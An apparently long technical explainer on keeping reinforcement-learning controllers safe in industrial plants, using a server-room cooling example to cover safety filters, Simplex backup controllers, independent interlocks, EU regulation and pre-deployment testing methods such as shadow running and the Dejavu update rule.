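Every filter that predicts the plant's response inherits its model's errors. Suppose the server room has a fouled coil, but its barrier filter uses b = 0.02 and α = 0.5. The policy always requests the minimum cooling. From 26 °C, the filter raises the command to 75 kW and predicts 26.5 °C, but the room reaches 26.65 °C. Five minutes later it is at 27.01 °C, and it eventually settles at 27.44 °C. Every command satisfies the condition according to the filter's predictions.

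Engineers can instead give the filter the worst plausible model. With b = 0.018, the filter keeps the room with the fouled coil within its limit and stops a room with a clean coil from settling above 26.6 °C. In the simplified equation, reaching the lower temperature means removing only about 1.7 kWh of extra heat, once. A real plant would use more energy, since cooling is usually less efficient when the room is cooler. Preparing for the long job requires much more cooling, because the room must start 2.88 °C cooler than a clean coil would require, which means removing an extra 12 kWh of heat. From 25 °C, that takes an hour and three quarters of full cooling with the fouled coil. If jobs could start without notice, the owner would have to keep the room below 22 °C permanently.

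A fixed margin is simpler. If the filter uses b = 0.02 but a limit of 26.55 °C, the room with the fouled coil settles just below 27 °C. A margin can also cover errors with no convenient worst case, such as sensor drift. The size needed depends on the filter. With α = 1, the filter lets the room reach the limit in one step, but it also tries to correct any excess in one step, so a margin of 0.23 °C is enough. With a smaller α, the room approaches the limit more gradually, but a constant error requires a larger margin. Neither margin is enough for the long job, which needs 2.88 °C at the start and less as the job proceeds.

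The filter can also estimate b while the plant runs:

b ≈ (T + 0.02 × Q − T(next))/u

If the room warms by 0.2 °C after a 100 kW command under the usual load, the estimate is 1.8/100 = 0.018. An error of 0.1 °C in the measured change would shift the estimate by 0.001, half the difference between a clean coil and a fouled one. If the estimate used the total change over an hour at 100 kW, the same error would shift it by less than 0.0001.

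An estimate over a whole hour responds slowly if a fan fails, and it can attribute the effect of one fault to another. At 100 kW, an unmetered 10 kW heat source has the same effect as the fouled coil. At 50 kW, the fouled coil loses only 1 °C of cooling for every ten steps, while the unmetered heat adds 2 °C, so a filter that attributes the warming to the coil will command too little cooling. A sensible compromise is to start with the worst plausible b, relax it only after consistent evidence, and return to it as soon as the room is warmer than predicted. The owner then pays for the caution mostly at the start and after unexpected events.

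### Training with the filter in place

Engineers can add a filter to a finished policy or train the policy with the filter already running. If the policy learns on real equipment, training with the filter means that unsafe commands are corrected during the early, clumsy attempts too. It can also speed up learning. In the spaceship tasks of Dalal and colleagues, a collision ended the episode, and the policy learned to reach the target only with the safety layer. Training with the filter also prepares the policy for the filtered commands that the plant will receive.

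A policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it. At 26.6 °C under the usual load, a filter that looks one step ahead raises every cooling command below 80 kW to 80 kW. Requests for 0 kW and 79 kW then have the same result and earn the same reward, so training doesn't steer the policy toward the safer request. If the filter later fails or an engineer switches it off, the room overheats in five minutes.

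Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train a policy when the shield replaces an unsafe command. The first assigns the replacement's reward to the original command, so even a good policy may routinely issue unsafe commands. The second penalizes the original command so that the policy learns to avoid it. Even with the penalty, they warn, the final policy may still issue unsafe commands, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

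Corrections can also interfere with the learning algorithm. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, algorithms that converge without a shield still converge with one if the policy receives the shield's internal state and the shield chooses replacements consistently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* argues that shields that simply reject commands lack convergence guarantees in deep RL. Its own shield is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the corrected result. The layer by Dalal and colleagues is also differentiable almost everywhere, but that calculation gives zero where the layer maps many requests to one command.

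For the server room, the best arrangement is probably to train with the filter on, penalize each correction slightly, and keep the penalty for hot steps. The hot-step penalty still matters because a filter that looks only one step ahead cannot prevent every breach, and without that penalty the policy would have no reason to cool the room before a job. The simulated plants should also vary while the filter's model stays fixed, so that the policy trains on cases where the correction is too small. If the filter then corrects far more commands on the physical plant than in simulation, that is an early sign that the two differ.

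## Backup controllers and independent protection

A safety filter corrects a policy's commands but leaves the policy in control of the plant. If the filter finds no safe command, or the policy's computer stops responding, a backup controller can take over. The backup is a conventional controller that engineers already trust. If it also fails, an interlock shuts the equipment down.

### The Simplex architecture

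The best-known way to arrange the takeover is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that factories could change their control software without stopping production. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a research department that improved a process on a pilot plant. The manager of the production line refused to install the improvement because the technician who wrote the control code had left the company and the last attempt to change the code had halted the process.

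Plants that needed high reliability usually ran copies of one program on several computers and used the majority output. The copies share every design error, and voting also makes upgrades harder. If only one of three computers runs a new program, the other two outvote it, but if two run it, the plant follows their output even when a bug makes it wrong.

Simplex uses two deliberately different controllers. Their commands may differ as long as both controllers meet the same safety requirements, an arrangement Sha and colleagues call analytic redundancy. One of their examples is the oxygen mask on an airliner, which keeps passengers alive by different means from the pressurized cabin. In a plant, the high-performance controller can be a neural network that nobody can verify, while the backup is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the plant and selects which controller's command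 reaches it. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other.

The safety argument requires a set of recoverable states and a decision module that always switches to the backup before the plant leaves that set. It does not depend on how the policy works. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the set for one particular backup, which must keep the plant in the set indefinitely when started from any state in it.

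This is stricter than asking whether some sequence of commands would work. Suppose the server room's backup is the feedback rule with K = 20. With the fouled coil, the room settles at 27.06 °C under that rule from any starting temperature, so the rule's recoverable set is empty, although full cooling could hold the room at 27 °C. A cruder backup that commands 120 kW whenever the room is above 25 °C and 100 kW otherwise can take over at any temperature up to 27 °C under the usual load.

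Engineers disagree about where to focus verification. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school thoroughly verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic so that the policy doesn't need certification. The other makes no assumptions about the backup. Its software simulates the backup's behavior while the plant runs, and can always return to the most recent trajectory it found safe. This approach resembles a predictive safety filter and likewise needs a good model and enough computing time.

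Engineers have to work out which states the backup controller can recover from, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the rule for each system, so the work does not carry over from one plant to the next.

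### When to switch

A common rule shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the plant could move in one time step. The backup takes over as soon as the plant leaves this smaller set. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) applies the same idea by switching to the backup when the plant could leave its safety region within the next update period.

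In the server room, let the load be 100 kW and the coil fouled, so that b = 0.018. The decision module reads the temperature continuously, but the backup's command takes one five-minute step to come into effect. Until then, the policy may give the worst command available to it. The switch must therefore come at

T(switch) = 27 − (0.02 × 100 − 0.018 × u_min)

where u_min is the lowest cooling power the policy may command. If the policy may switch the cooling off, u_min is zero, the room can warm by 2 °C during the handover, and the switch must come at 25.0 °C. The room normally runs at 25 °C, so the policy would lose control as soon as the room got any warmer than usual.

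If the software raises every command below 80 kW to 80 kW, the room can warm by at most 2 − 1.44 = 0.56 °C during the handover, whatever the policy commands. A switch at 26.44 °C is then early enough, so the policy can stay in control up to a temperature 1.44 °C higher than before.

Other conditions change the thresholds:

| Condition | Policy may switch cooling off | Policy must command at least 80 kW |
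|---|---|---|
| Usual load | 25.0 °C | 26.44 °C |
| Interlock trips at 26.8 °C | 24.8 °C | 26.24 °C |
| Module reads the temperature only every five minutes | 23.0 °C | 25.88 °C |
| Start of the 15-minute, 130 kW computing job | 23.52 °C | 24.96 °C |

The backup must finish taking over before the interlock trips, or the interlock will shut down servers that the backup could have kept running. Infrequent readings make this harder because the room may warm for a whole step before the module detects it, and for another during the handover. At the start of the job, even full cooling cannot remove all the heat, so the room must be cooler when the backup takes over.

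A fixed minimum can cause overcooling. If the load drops to 60 kW at night, 80 kW of cooling lowers the temperature by 0.24 °C per step, or almost 3 °C an hour, and the policy cannot prevent this. Engineers could instead set the minimum at 80% of the current load. At 60 kW, the policy could then reduce cooling to 48 kW, and the switch would come at 26.66 °C. But the protection would then depend on the load meter, and a low reading would make the minimum too low.

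### Handing over and handing back

A switch from 80 to 120 kW is a sudden change for fans and valves. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) names such jumps as one of the two main difficulties with Simplex, next to the design of the switching rule. Its remedy is to blend the two commands:

u = w × u_policy + (1 − w) × u_backup

The weight w is 1 while the policy has full control and 0 once the backup does. If w falls to zero in three equal steps, the command rises from 80 kW to 93, 107 and then 120 kW. The fouled room can warm by 0.56, 0.32 and 0.08 °C before full cooling starts, so the switch has to begin at 26.04 °C instead of the 26.44 °C for an abrupt switch, which reduces the policy's operating range by 0.4 °C.

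*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy* uses RL to find the blending weights. For a hard limit, this is harder to justify than a fixed schedule, because a learned component then sets how much influence the trusted controller has. Blended designs are difficult to certify formally either way, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, which gives this as one reason to prefer a plain switch.

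The decision module must also determine when to return control to the policy. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the return once the plant is safe and stable. If the server room's module returned control at 26.4 °C, just below the threshold, the two controllers could alternate all day. If it waited until 25.5 °C, the backup might need about 50 minutes of full cooling to bring the room down from 27 °C. A policy that still behaves badly can then warm the room back to the threshold in less than ten minutes. The module should count the handovers and, after perhaps the third in a day, keep the backup in control until an engineer has found the cause.

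Some handovers to the backup controller are unnecessary because the policy would have corrected itself. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the backup sends the policy limited information to make these handovers rarer. This does not weaken the safety argument as long as the backup does not depend on anything from the policy.

### Google's cooling system of 2018

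*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system with many of these features that ran the cooling in several Google data centres. An earlier version, from 2016, only recommended settings. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether they could get the savings without it.

In the new version, software in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

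| Mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discard actions in which the system has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Check actions against the operators' constraints in the cloud, then against the local control system's own constraints |
| Constant communication | Keep the cloud software and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Detect violations of the safety constraints |
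| Automatic failover | Go to a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevent sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when AI control ends |
| Human override | Let operators overrule the AI or end its control at any time |

The last five resemble Simplex, except that the automatic failover happens after a violation, whereas Simplex switches while the plant is still recoverable. Such a failover can protect a hard limit only if the monitored constraint is stricter than the limit. In the server room, a constraint at 26.44 °C would leave time for the handover, but one at 27 °C would not.

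Google also kept the system within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings in return. Even so, Gamble and Gao reported average savings of around 30%, up from 12% when autonomous control began nine months earlier. Part of the gain came from using winter weather to produce colder water than normal, a method the operators had not expected. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the operating range as the technology matured.

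The 30% refers to the energy needed per unit of cooling, compared with the plants' past performance. This comparison is weaker evidence than the alternating days in Trane's buildings, because other changes to the plants over those months could also have affected the result. Gamble and Gao explain the design of the safeguards but give no figures for violations or failovers, which would show how often the plants needed them.

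Gamble and Gao never call the system RL, so their account does not settle the dispute over whether it used RL or predictive control. The safeguards would work with either method.

### Staying close to a trusted controller

A trusted controller can also serve as a standard of comparison while the policy continues to control the plant. Yang, Li and colleagues bound the policy's total cost at every step of every episode, allowing it to be only slightly higher than that of the trusted controller, which they call the policy prior.

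The bound is difficult to enforce because the prior isn't running, so after an hour under the policy, nobody can measure how warm the room would have been under the prior. Yang and colleagues therefore limit how far each command differs from the one the prior would give in the room's present state, a difference the software can measure. Their algorithm calculates how much deviation the remaining slack allows and moves any command that exceeds it to the nearest permitted one.

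The calculation assumes that the prior limits the effect of a disturbance. If two rooms start 0.5 °C apart and both run under the prior, engineers must know the largest difference that could remain after each step. For the feedback rule with K = 50 and the fouled coil, the difference shrinks to a tenth of its previous value at each step, as long as the rule asks for no more than 120 kW. If it asks for more in both rooms, both get full cooling power and the difference stops shrinking.

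The guarantee is useful, but it limits the total cost relative to the prior, not the temperature at each step. Suppose the cost of a step is the number of degrees above 25 °C, and the policy may exceed the prior's total by 0.2 per step. A policy that copies the prior for an hour (12 steps) builds up 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 units of slack. It can then use that slack to keep the room 0.6 °C warmer than the prior would for four steps. If the prior would have held the room at 26.72 °C, the policy can hold it at 27.32 °C for those 20 minutes without violating the bound.

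In another approach, safe fallback, software checks each of the policy's commands separately and replaces any that fails with the trusted controller's command. This suits multi-energy systems, which supply a site with several forms of energy, such as electricity and heat. Suppose the site needs 500 kW of heat, its heat store can supply 100 kW, and the policy's settings would make the boiler and generator produce 350 kW. The total is 50 kW short, so the software uses the settings from a hand-written rule instead. At the next step, it checks the policy's new settings.

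No optimization is necessary, and the check can be any formula the engineers trust. But a check that covers only the present step has the same weakness as a filter that looks one step ahead. If the site's machines can produce at most 450 kW of heat, a policy that drains the heat store in the afternoon may pass every check until the evening, when demand reaches 500 kW and the hand-written rule has no safe settings either.

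*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that Luo and colleagues' system also returned control to the existing rules when none of its candidate commands was safe. That is a sensible default, but having no safe command can mean that the plant is already in a dangerous state, and the existing rules may not be able to return it to a safe one.

### Why an interlock should share nothing with the policy

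The policy, the filter and the backup controller may all use the same temperature sensor, so one sensor fault can defeat them all even when each works as designed. Suppose the sensor reads 0.5 °C low. The decision module switches to the backup at a reading of 26.44 °C, when the room is actually at 26.94 °C, and the room can reach 27.5 °C before the backup takes effect. An interlock on the same sensor would also trip too late, at a reading of 26.8 °C, when the room is actually at 27.3 °C.

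Suppose the control layers let the room overheat once a year, and the interlock fails to respond one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the room overheats without a shutdown about once a century. But if a fifth of the overheating events happen because the sensor reads low, an interlock on the same sensor misses all of them, and the room overheats without a shutdown about once every five years. Making the interlock itself more reliable would barely help.

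Shared software causes similar problems. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Its guarantee requires the backup and the decision module to run correctly in every control cycle. If the policy's neural network takes up all the processor's time, a decision module on the same computer may never switch to the backup. An interlock should therefore run on its own hardware, preferably without a prediction model. The agencies led by CISA warn that attackers can manipulate AI software to bypass safety measures, so nobody should be able to change the interlock's trip point through the policy's network connection.

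An interlock that shares a power supply with the cooling can fail just when the plant needs protection. If a power cut stops both while the servers continue on batteries, the room warms from 25 to 27 °C in five minutes. The interlock needs either its own supply or a design that shuts the servers down whenever the interlock loses power.

Two international standards describe the usual practice. IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. IEC 61511 calls for keeping the safety system independent of the ordinary control system. The two can share some parts, but if the failure of one device could both create the danger and disable the protection, engineers have to show by analysis that the remaining risk is acceptable. The failures of a learned policy are hard to list in advance, so it is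 easier to justify a safety system that shares no sensors, software or power supply with the policy than to defend such an analysis.

Separation also keeps the safety system simple, as Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum argue in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. An interlock that compares one temperature with one limit is easy to inspect and test. If it shared code with the policy, engineers would have to examine the policy too.

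Standards for AI in this role are at an earlier stage. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. The arrangements it covers include the one described here, in which AI-controlled equipment relies on conventional safety functions. ISO and IEC have since worked on a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440.

### Failures that remain possible

Two separate sensors can still be wrong together. A technician may calibrate both against the same faulty thermometer, or install both in a cool corner while a rack across the room overheats. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that redundant computers also remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the faults they share. In the server room, the interlock could use the temperature inside the servers while the policy uses the air temperature.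 A growing difference between the two would warn the operators before either layer had to act.

Repeated trips can cause problems even when every layer works. Each trip stops the servers, and an operator who has restarted them four times in a week may be tempted to raise the trip point or bypass the interlock. False alarms make this more likely. If a monitor checks the room every five minutes and wrongly triggers a handover in 0.1% of checks, it causes about 105 false handovers a year. If two real faults also occur, 98% of handovers are false, even though the monitor is right 99.9% of the time. The agencies advise owners to compare false alarms with real faults in this way, and they warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

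If a policy runs the cooling for a year without incident, the operators may also lose the skill to run it by hand. CISA and its partners list this loss of skill among the main risks of AI in industrial control. They recommend that staff practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors and their own senses, and that they have written procedures to follow when its output is wrong.

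A backup controller can get out of date in much the same way. Its engineers may have tuned it for a clean coil and fewer servers, and nobody will notice until it has to take over. Running the backup for one scheduled day each month would test it under mild conditions and give the operators practice. This would sacrifice some of the energy savings, but comparing the two controllers each month would also show whether the main one still saves energy.

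### What official bodies ask for

In their voluntary guidance of 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners ask owners to make sure that every process under AI control can return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also ask owners to set thresholds for that return, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls below an acceptable level. The agencies give no numbers for these thresholds, which depend on the plant.

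Adding AI to a plant creates new ways for the plant to fail. The agencies want owners to include these failures in existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Operators should control whether AI features in purchased equipment are turned on. The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

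The agencies prefer systems in which the plant sends data out but gives outside software no permanent access. This conflicts with a design like Google's, in which a policy in the cloud sends commands every five minutes. An owner can instead run the policy on site or, as Google did, rely on a local controller that checks each command and can refuse it.

In the European Union, the AI Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems, including safety components in critical infrastructure such as the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The current definition of a safety component, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also covers components whose failure would endanger health, safety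 or property.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the explanation of intended purpose. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the regulation's introductory text, AI intended solely for performance optimization, efficiency or automation has no safety function. Judged by intended purpose, an energy-saving policy therefore has no safety function, but a learned safety filter in the same plant probably does.

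The policy could still qualify because of the harm its failure could cause. If a bad command could overheat a plant and injure someone, the second part of the definition seems to apply, whatever the provider intended. An owner with an independent interlock can argue more strongly that a failure of the policy alone endangers nobody. Independent protection may thus affect a policy's legal status as well as its safety, although regulators and courts have not settled how far that argument goes.

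None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for rules on the listed high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure. The rules for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management in the companies that provide it. A company building a learned safety filter therefore has no European standard yet for how the filter should perform.

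## Testing a policy before it takes control

A backup controller and an interlock limit the damage a bad policy can do, but the owner still has to decide when to let the policy run the plant. Several tests can help with that decision. The safest tests use only computers, but they reveal the least about the real equipment.

| Test | What controls the plant during the test | What the test can miss |
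|---|---|---|
| Held-out simulators | The old controller, as usual | Errors that all the simulators share |
| Hardware in the loop | The old controller, as usual | Wrong physics in the simulated plant |
| Shadow running | The old controller, while the policy only recommends | Where the policy's own commands would lead |
| Off-policy evaluation | The old controller, with some random variation | Commands the old controller never gives, and changes in the plant |
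| Staged authority | The policy, within narrow bounds | Behavior outside those bounds |

### Simulators the policy has not seen

A policy can score well by exploiting errors in the simulators it trained on, so engineers test it on simulators it hasn't trained on. In the simplest statistical check, they run the policy in randomly drawn scenarios and look for violations. If the probability of a violation in each run is 1%, the chance of 459 clean runs in a row is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 1%. After 459 clean runs, engineers can therefore be 99% confident that the probability is at most 1%.

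Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built a check of this kind into training. When the policy broke a limit in a sampled scenario, they added that scenario to the training set, trained the policy further and restarted the check with new scenarios. When the policy passed, they enlarged the range of starting states and repeated the process. They applied this method to a pendulum on a cart and to a small four-rotor drone.

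Standard RL policies failed the same check, even though they had been trained to convergence with domain randomization. A policy trained with a Lagrangian constraint broke a limit in 2.55% of the cart scenarios and 47.62% of the drone scenarios.

Before flying the real drone, Curcio and colleagues ran their policies in a second, more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer. Policies from the first stage of training had passed the statistical check for a small range of starting states but could not complete the course in this simulator. The final policies completed the course and later flew the real drone in wind from a powerful fan. A conventional controller with a mathematical safety proof failed in that wind because its proof covered only a simplified linear model.

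The statistical result likewise applies only to the distribution of scenarios the engineers sampled. A server room policy tested on coils with b between 0.018 and 0.022 could pass any number of simulated days and still overheat the room once b falls to 0.017.

A 1% violation rate is also high for a hard limit. If each scenario is one day, it allows violations on three or four days a year. A 99% chance of a year without violations requires a daily risk of 1 in 36,000, and supporting that figure takes about 166,000 simulated days without a violation. A fast simulator can produce that many, but the resulting risk estimate applies only to the simulated plant.

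### Trying each command in a digital twin

A simulator can also test individual commands while the plant is running. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes a platform that does this for data centre cooling, with a digital twin that combines physical equations and models fitted to data. Engineers first calibrate the twin with historical records and train a collection of policies in it. The software then repeats these steps:

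1. Read the sensors and update the twin's state and parameters.
2. Collect a candidate command from each suitable policy.
3. Try each candidate in the twin.
4. Replace any unsafe candidate with the nearest safe command.
5. Choose the best of the resulting commands.
6. Send it to the plant, if necessary after an expert has checked it.

The expert can approve the command, change it or choose a more conservative policy.

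The case study used a twin of a real data centre, where the air entering the servers had to stay between 18 and 27 °C. Policies that controlled the air temperature and fan speed used 3.08% less energy than a conventional rule-based strategy. Adding control of the chilled water temperature raised the saving to 4.09%. The water was colder, so the chillers used more power, but the pumps and fans saved more than the chillers added. Neither strategy broke a temperature or humidity limit.

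These results all come from the twin in which the policies had trained, so they do not show how much the policies would save in the physical data centre or whether they would keep its servers cool. The twin reproduced six measured quantities with average errors of 0.5 to 2.9%. The error for the cooling plant's total power was 1.86%, which is larger than the difference between the two savings, although much of it may cancel when the savings are compared. The six quantities did not include the temperature of the air entering the servers, which is the quantity with the limit.

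Testing a policy in the same model it was trained in can reveal that it trained too briefly or reacts badly to an unusual state, but cannot reveal a mistake that the model and the policy share. For example, if both use b = 0.02, a command of 80 kW at 26.6 °C under the usual load passes the test, although it would put the room with the fouled coil over its limit.

Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate policies are unsafe, ten because they trained badly and ten because the simulator overestimates the cooling. Testing on the twin can catch the first ten but will miss the second ten, so ten of the 90 approved policies are still unsafe. Choosing the policy with the best score increases the risk of picking an unsafe one if the overestimate also makes unsafe policies look efficient.

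The live updates are the best reason to expect more from DCVerse. If recent readings move the twin's b to 0.018, the twin predicts the breach and raises the command to 88.9 kW. The check is then valuable because the twin contains information that the policy's training did not. The expert adds less independent information than it might seem, since the evidence on the screen comes largely from the twin. The test would be stronger if it used a separately built model and some plant records were kept out of training.

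### Real control equipment and shadow running

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the policy runs on the computer that will later control the plant. That computer exchanges signals with the real network and local controllers, but a simulator replaces the physical equipment. For the server room, engineers could use the actual cooling controller and feed it simulated temperatures.

This test can reveal late messages, swapped wires, mismatched units and a neural network that takes too long to compute a command. Engineers can also unplug the network cable or freeze a sensor reading to see whether the backup takes over in time. They can simulate a complete cooling failure without endangering any servers. But if b is 0.02 in the simulated room and 0.018 in the real one, the policy will provide too little cooling even if every signal arrives correctly.

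In shadow running, the policy receives live readings from the real plant and computes commands, which the software records but does not carry out. This exposes the policy to real noise, missing data and unusual days, and engineers can compare its commands with those of the old controller.

It also tests the model. With the fouled coil, the old controller needs about 111 kW to hold the room at 25 °C under the usual load. A model with b = 0.02 predicts that this command will cool the room to 24.78 °C. When the reading stays at 25 °C step after step, engineers can tell that the model is wrong before the policy takes control.

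Shadow running cannot show how the plant would behave under the policy, because the old controller keeps correcting the temperature. Suppose the coil is clean and the policy recommends 90 kW at 25 °C. The old controller sends 100 kW, the room stays at 25 °C, and the policy recommends 90 kW again. Each logged recommendation would have warmed the room only to a harmless 25.2 °C. If the policy controlled the plant and kept sending 90 kW, the room would reach 27 °C after 50 minutes. The policy might change its command as the room warmed, but the log contains no recommendations for 26 °C with which to check.

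Operators can also carry out some recommendations by hand, as they did with Google's 2016 cooling system. Gamble and Gao report that operators learned from it, for example, to spread the cooling load over more machines. This tests real commands with a person screening them, but people will mostly carry out the recommendations that already make sense to them, so the test provides little evidence about the ones they reject.

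### Re-scoring the old controller's data

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by an old policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. It usually relies on the importance weight, which is the probability that the new policy would give a command divided by the probability that the old policy would.

Suppose the old controller chooses between 100 kW and 90 kW of cooling at random:

| Command | Old controller | Candidate | Weight |
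|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| 90 kW | 20% | 40% | 2 |

The weights multiply along a trajectory, which is a recorded sequence of states and commands. If the old controller commanded 90, 100 and 90 kW, the weight after three steps is 2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3. A hot step at that point counts three times, because the candidate would produce this sequence three times as often as the old controller. Averaged over enough trajectories, the weighted cost equals the candidate's expected cost on the real plant, and calculating it doesn't require a model of the room.

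Over long periods, the weights become extreme. In this example, the average squared weight is 1.25 after one decision and about 10²⁸ after a day of 288 decisions, so a few rare days would dominate any estimate. If the candidate chose 90 kW only 21% of the time, the average squared weight after a day would be 1.2. The method therefore works best for small changes to a policy.

### How Dejavu decides on an update

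Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) turns this estimate into a rule for installing policies. It starts with a baseline policy that is already running safely.

1. Train a candidate in a simulator, with a penalty for departing from the baseline, and then stop changing it.
2. Record trajectories of the baseline on the real plant and re-score them with importance weights.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost.
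4. If the bound is within the cost limit, install the candidate as the new baseline.
5. Otherwise collect more trajectories. If the candidate still fails when its data budget runs out, reject it and train another.

The bound comes from an imaginary betting game. Let Y be a trajectory's re-scored cost divided by its largest possible value, so that Y lies between 0 and 1, and let m be the highest acceptable average. A gambler starts with a capital K of 1 and bets that each Y will be below m:

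K(next) = K × (1 + λ × (m − Y))

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing Y. The game is fair if the candidate's true average is m, and the gambler loses on average if it is higher. In both cases, by Ville's inequality, the probability that K ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A capital of 1/α is therefore strong evidence that the true average is below m.

With m = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the candidate passes when the capital reaches 20. A trajectory with zero cost (Y = 0) multiplies the capital by 1.05, and one with Y = 0.3 multiplies it by 0.9. If every trajectory has zero cost, the candidate passes after 62 trajectories.

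The method is practical because it limits the chance of ever passing an unsafe policy, however many times engineers check. They can check the result after every batch of data and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Repeating an ordinary 5% test in this way would give an unsafe candidate many chances to pass by luck.

A plant may receive many updates over its lifetime, each with its own chance of error. Earlier methods such as high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) control the error of one test at a time, so the total risk grows with the number of tests. Dejavu sets a fixed limit on the lifetime risk of error and divides it among all future tests. The basic shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1, however many tests follow.

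Tangri and Calliess set the error budget for the tests at 7.5% and allowed another 2.5% for the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe. If the method's assumptions hold, the probability that any installed policy ever exceeds the cost limit is at most 10%. The method reserves part of each share of the budget in case a candidate fails, so the first test has an error level of 1.9%. If that candidate passes, its level carries over to the next test, which gets 2.7%. After a rejection, the trajectories already collected can be reused for the next candidate.

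The simulator affects only how much data a candidate policy needs. An optimistic simulator produces candidates whose real cost is close to the limit or above it. When random variation is the main difficulty, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of trajectories needed. A candidate above the limit can pass only by luck, and the error budget accounts for that possibility.

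The guarantee also requires that engineers never use data from the current baseline to train or choose a candidate. This conflicts with a twin like DCVerse's, which learns continuously from the running plant. To keep both the guarantee and the twin, an owner could stop updating the twin when a new baseline starts, or set aside separate data for the test.

### Three benchmarks and three rivals

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks. The "real" environment in each was also a simulation, with parameters that made it more dangerous than the training simulator.

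| Task | What counts as a cost | How the "real" version differs | Average steps Dejavu used there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Speed above 3.21 m/s | Motor gain 10 to 30% higher, body up to 10% lighter, less damping | 9.57 million |
| Navigating robot | Entering a hazard zone | Similar changes, and commands take effect one step late | 8.65 million |
| Crossing a frozen lake | Stepping on an icy tile | Moves succeed 30 to 40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

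The experiments used 20 random seeds per method. Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was safe but barely improved on its initial policy. CPO, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

SPiDR, which trains with a penalty for disagreement among simulators, was also safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. It used no "real" data during the runs, but Tangri and Calliess had chosen its penalty weight by trying several values in the "real" environment.

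Twenty runs are too few to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails at most 10% of the time. Even if none of the runs failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 14%.

Dejavu caps the cumulative weights at about 2.7 so that no single trajectory can dominate. Its guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap, but some did in the experiments. Capping can only lower the estimated cost, so any error it causes makes the candidate look safer. On the running robot, the average weight after capping was 0.80 instead of 1. If that loss was the same at every step, the estimated cost could be up to 20 units too low, while the cost limit was 5. The evidence that those policies were safe therefore comes from separate test episodes as well as the theorem.

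### Dejavu on a slow plant

Each of the two robot tasks had a total budget of 10 million "real" steps. Running that many steps would take 56 hours at 50 decisions per second, the rate of Curcio and colleagues' drone, but 95 years at one decision every five minutes. At the slower rate, the initial policy's safety check alone, with 256 trajectories of 1,000 steps, would take nearly two and a half years.

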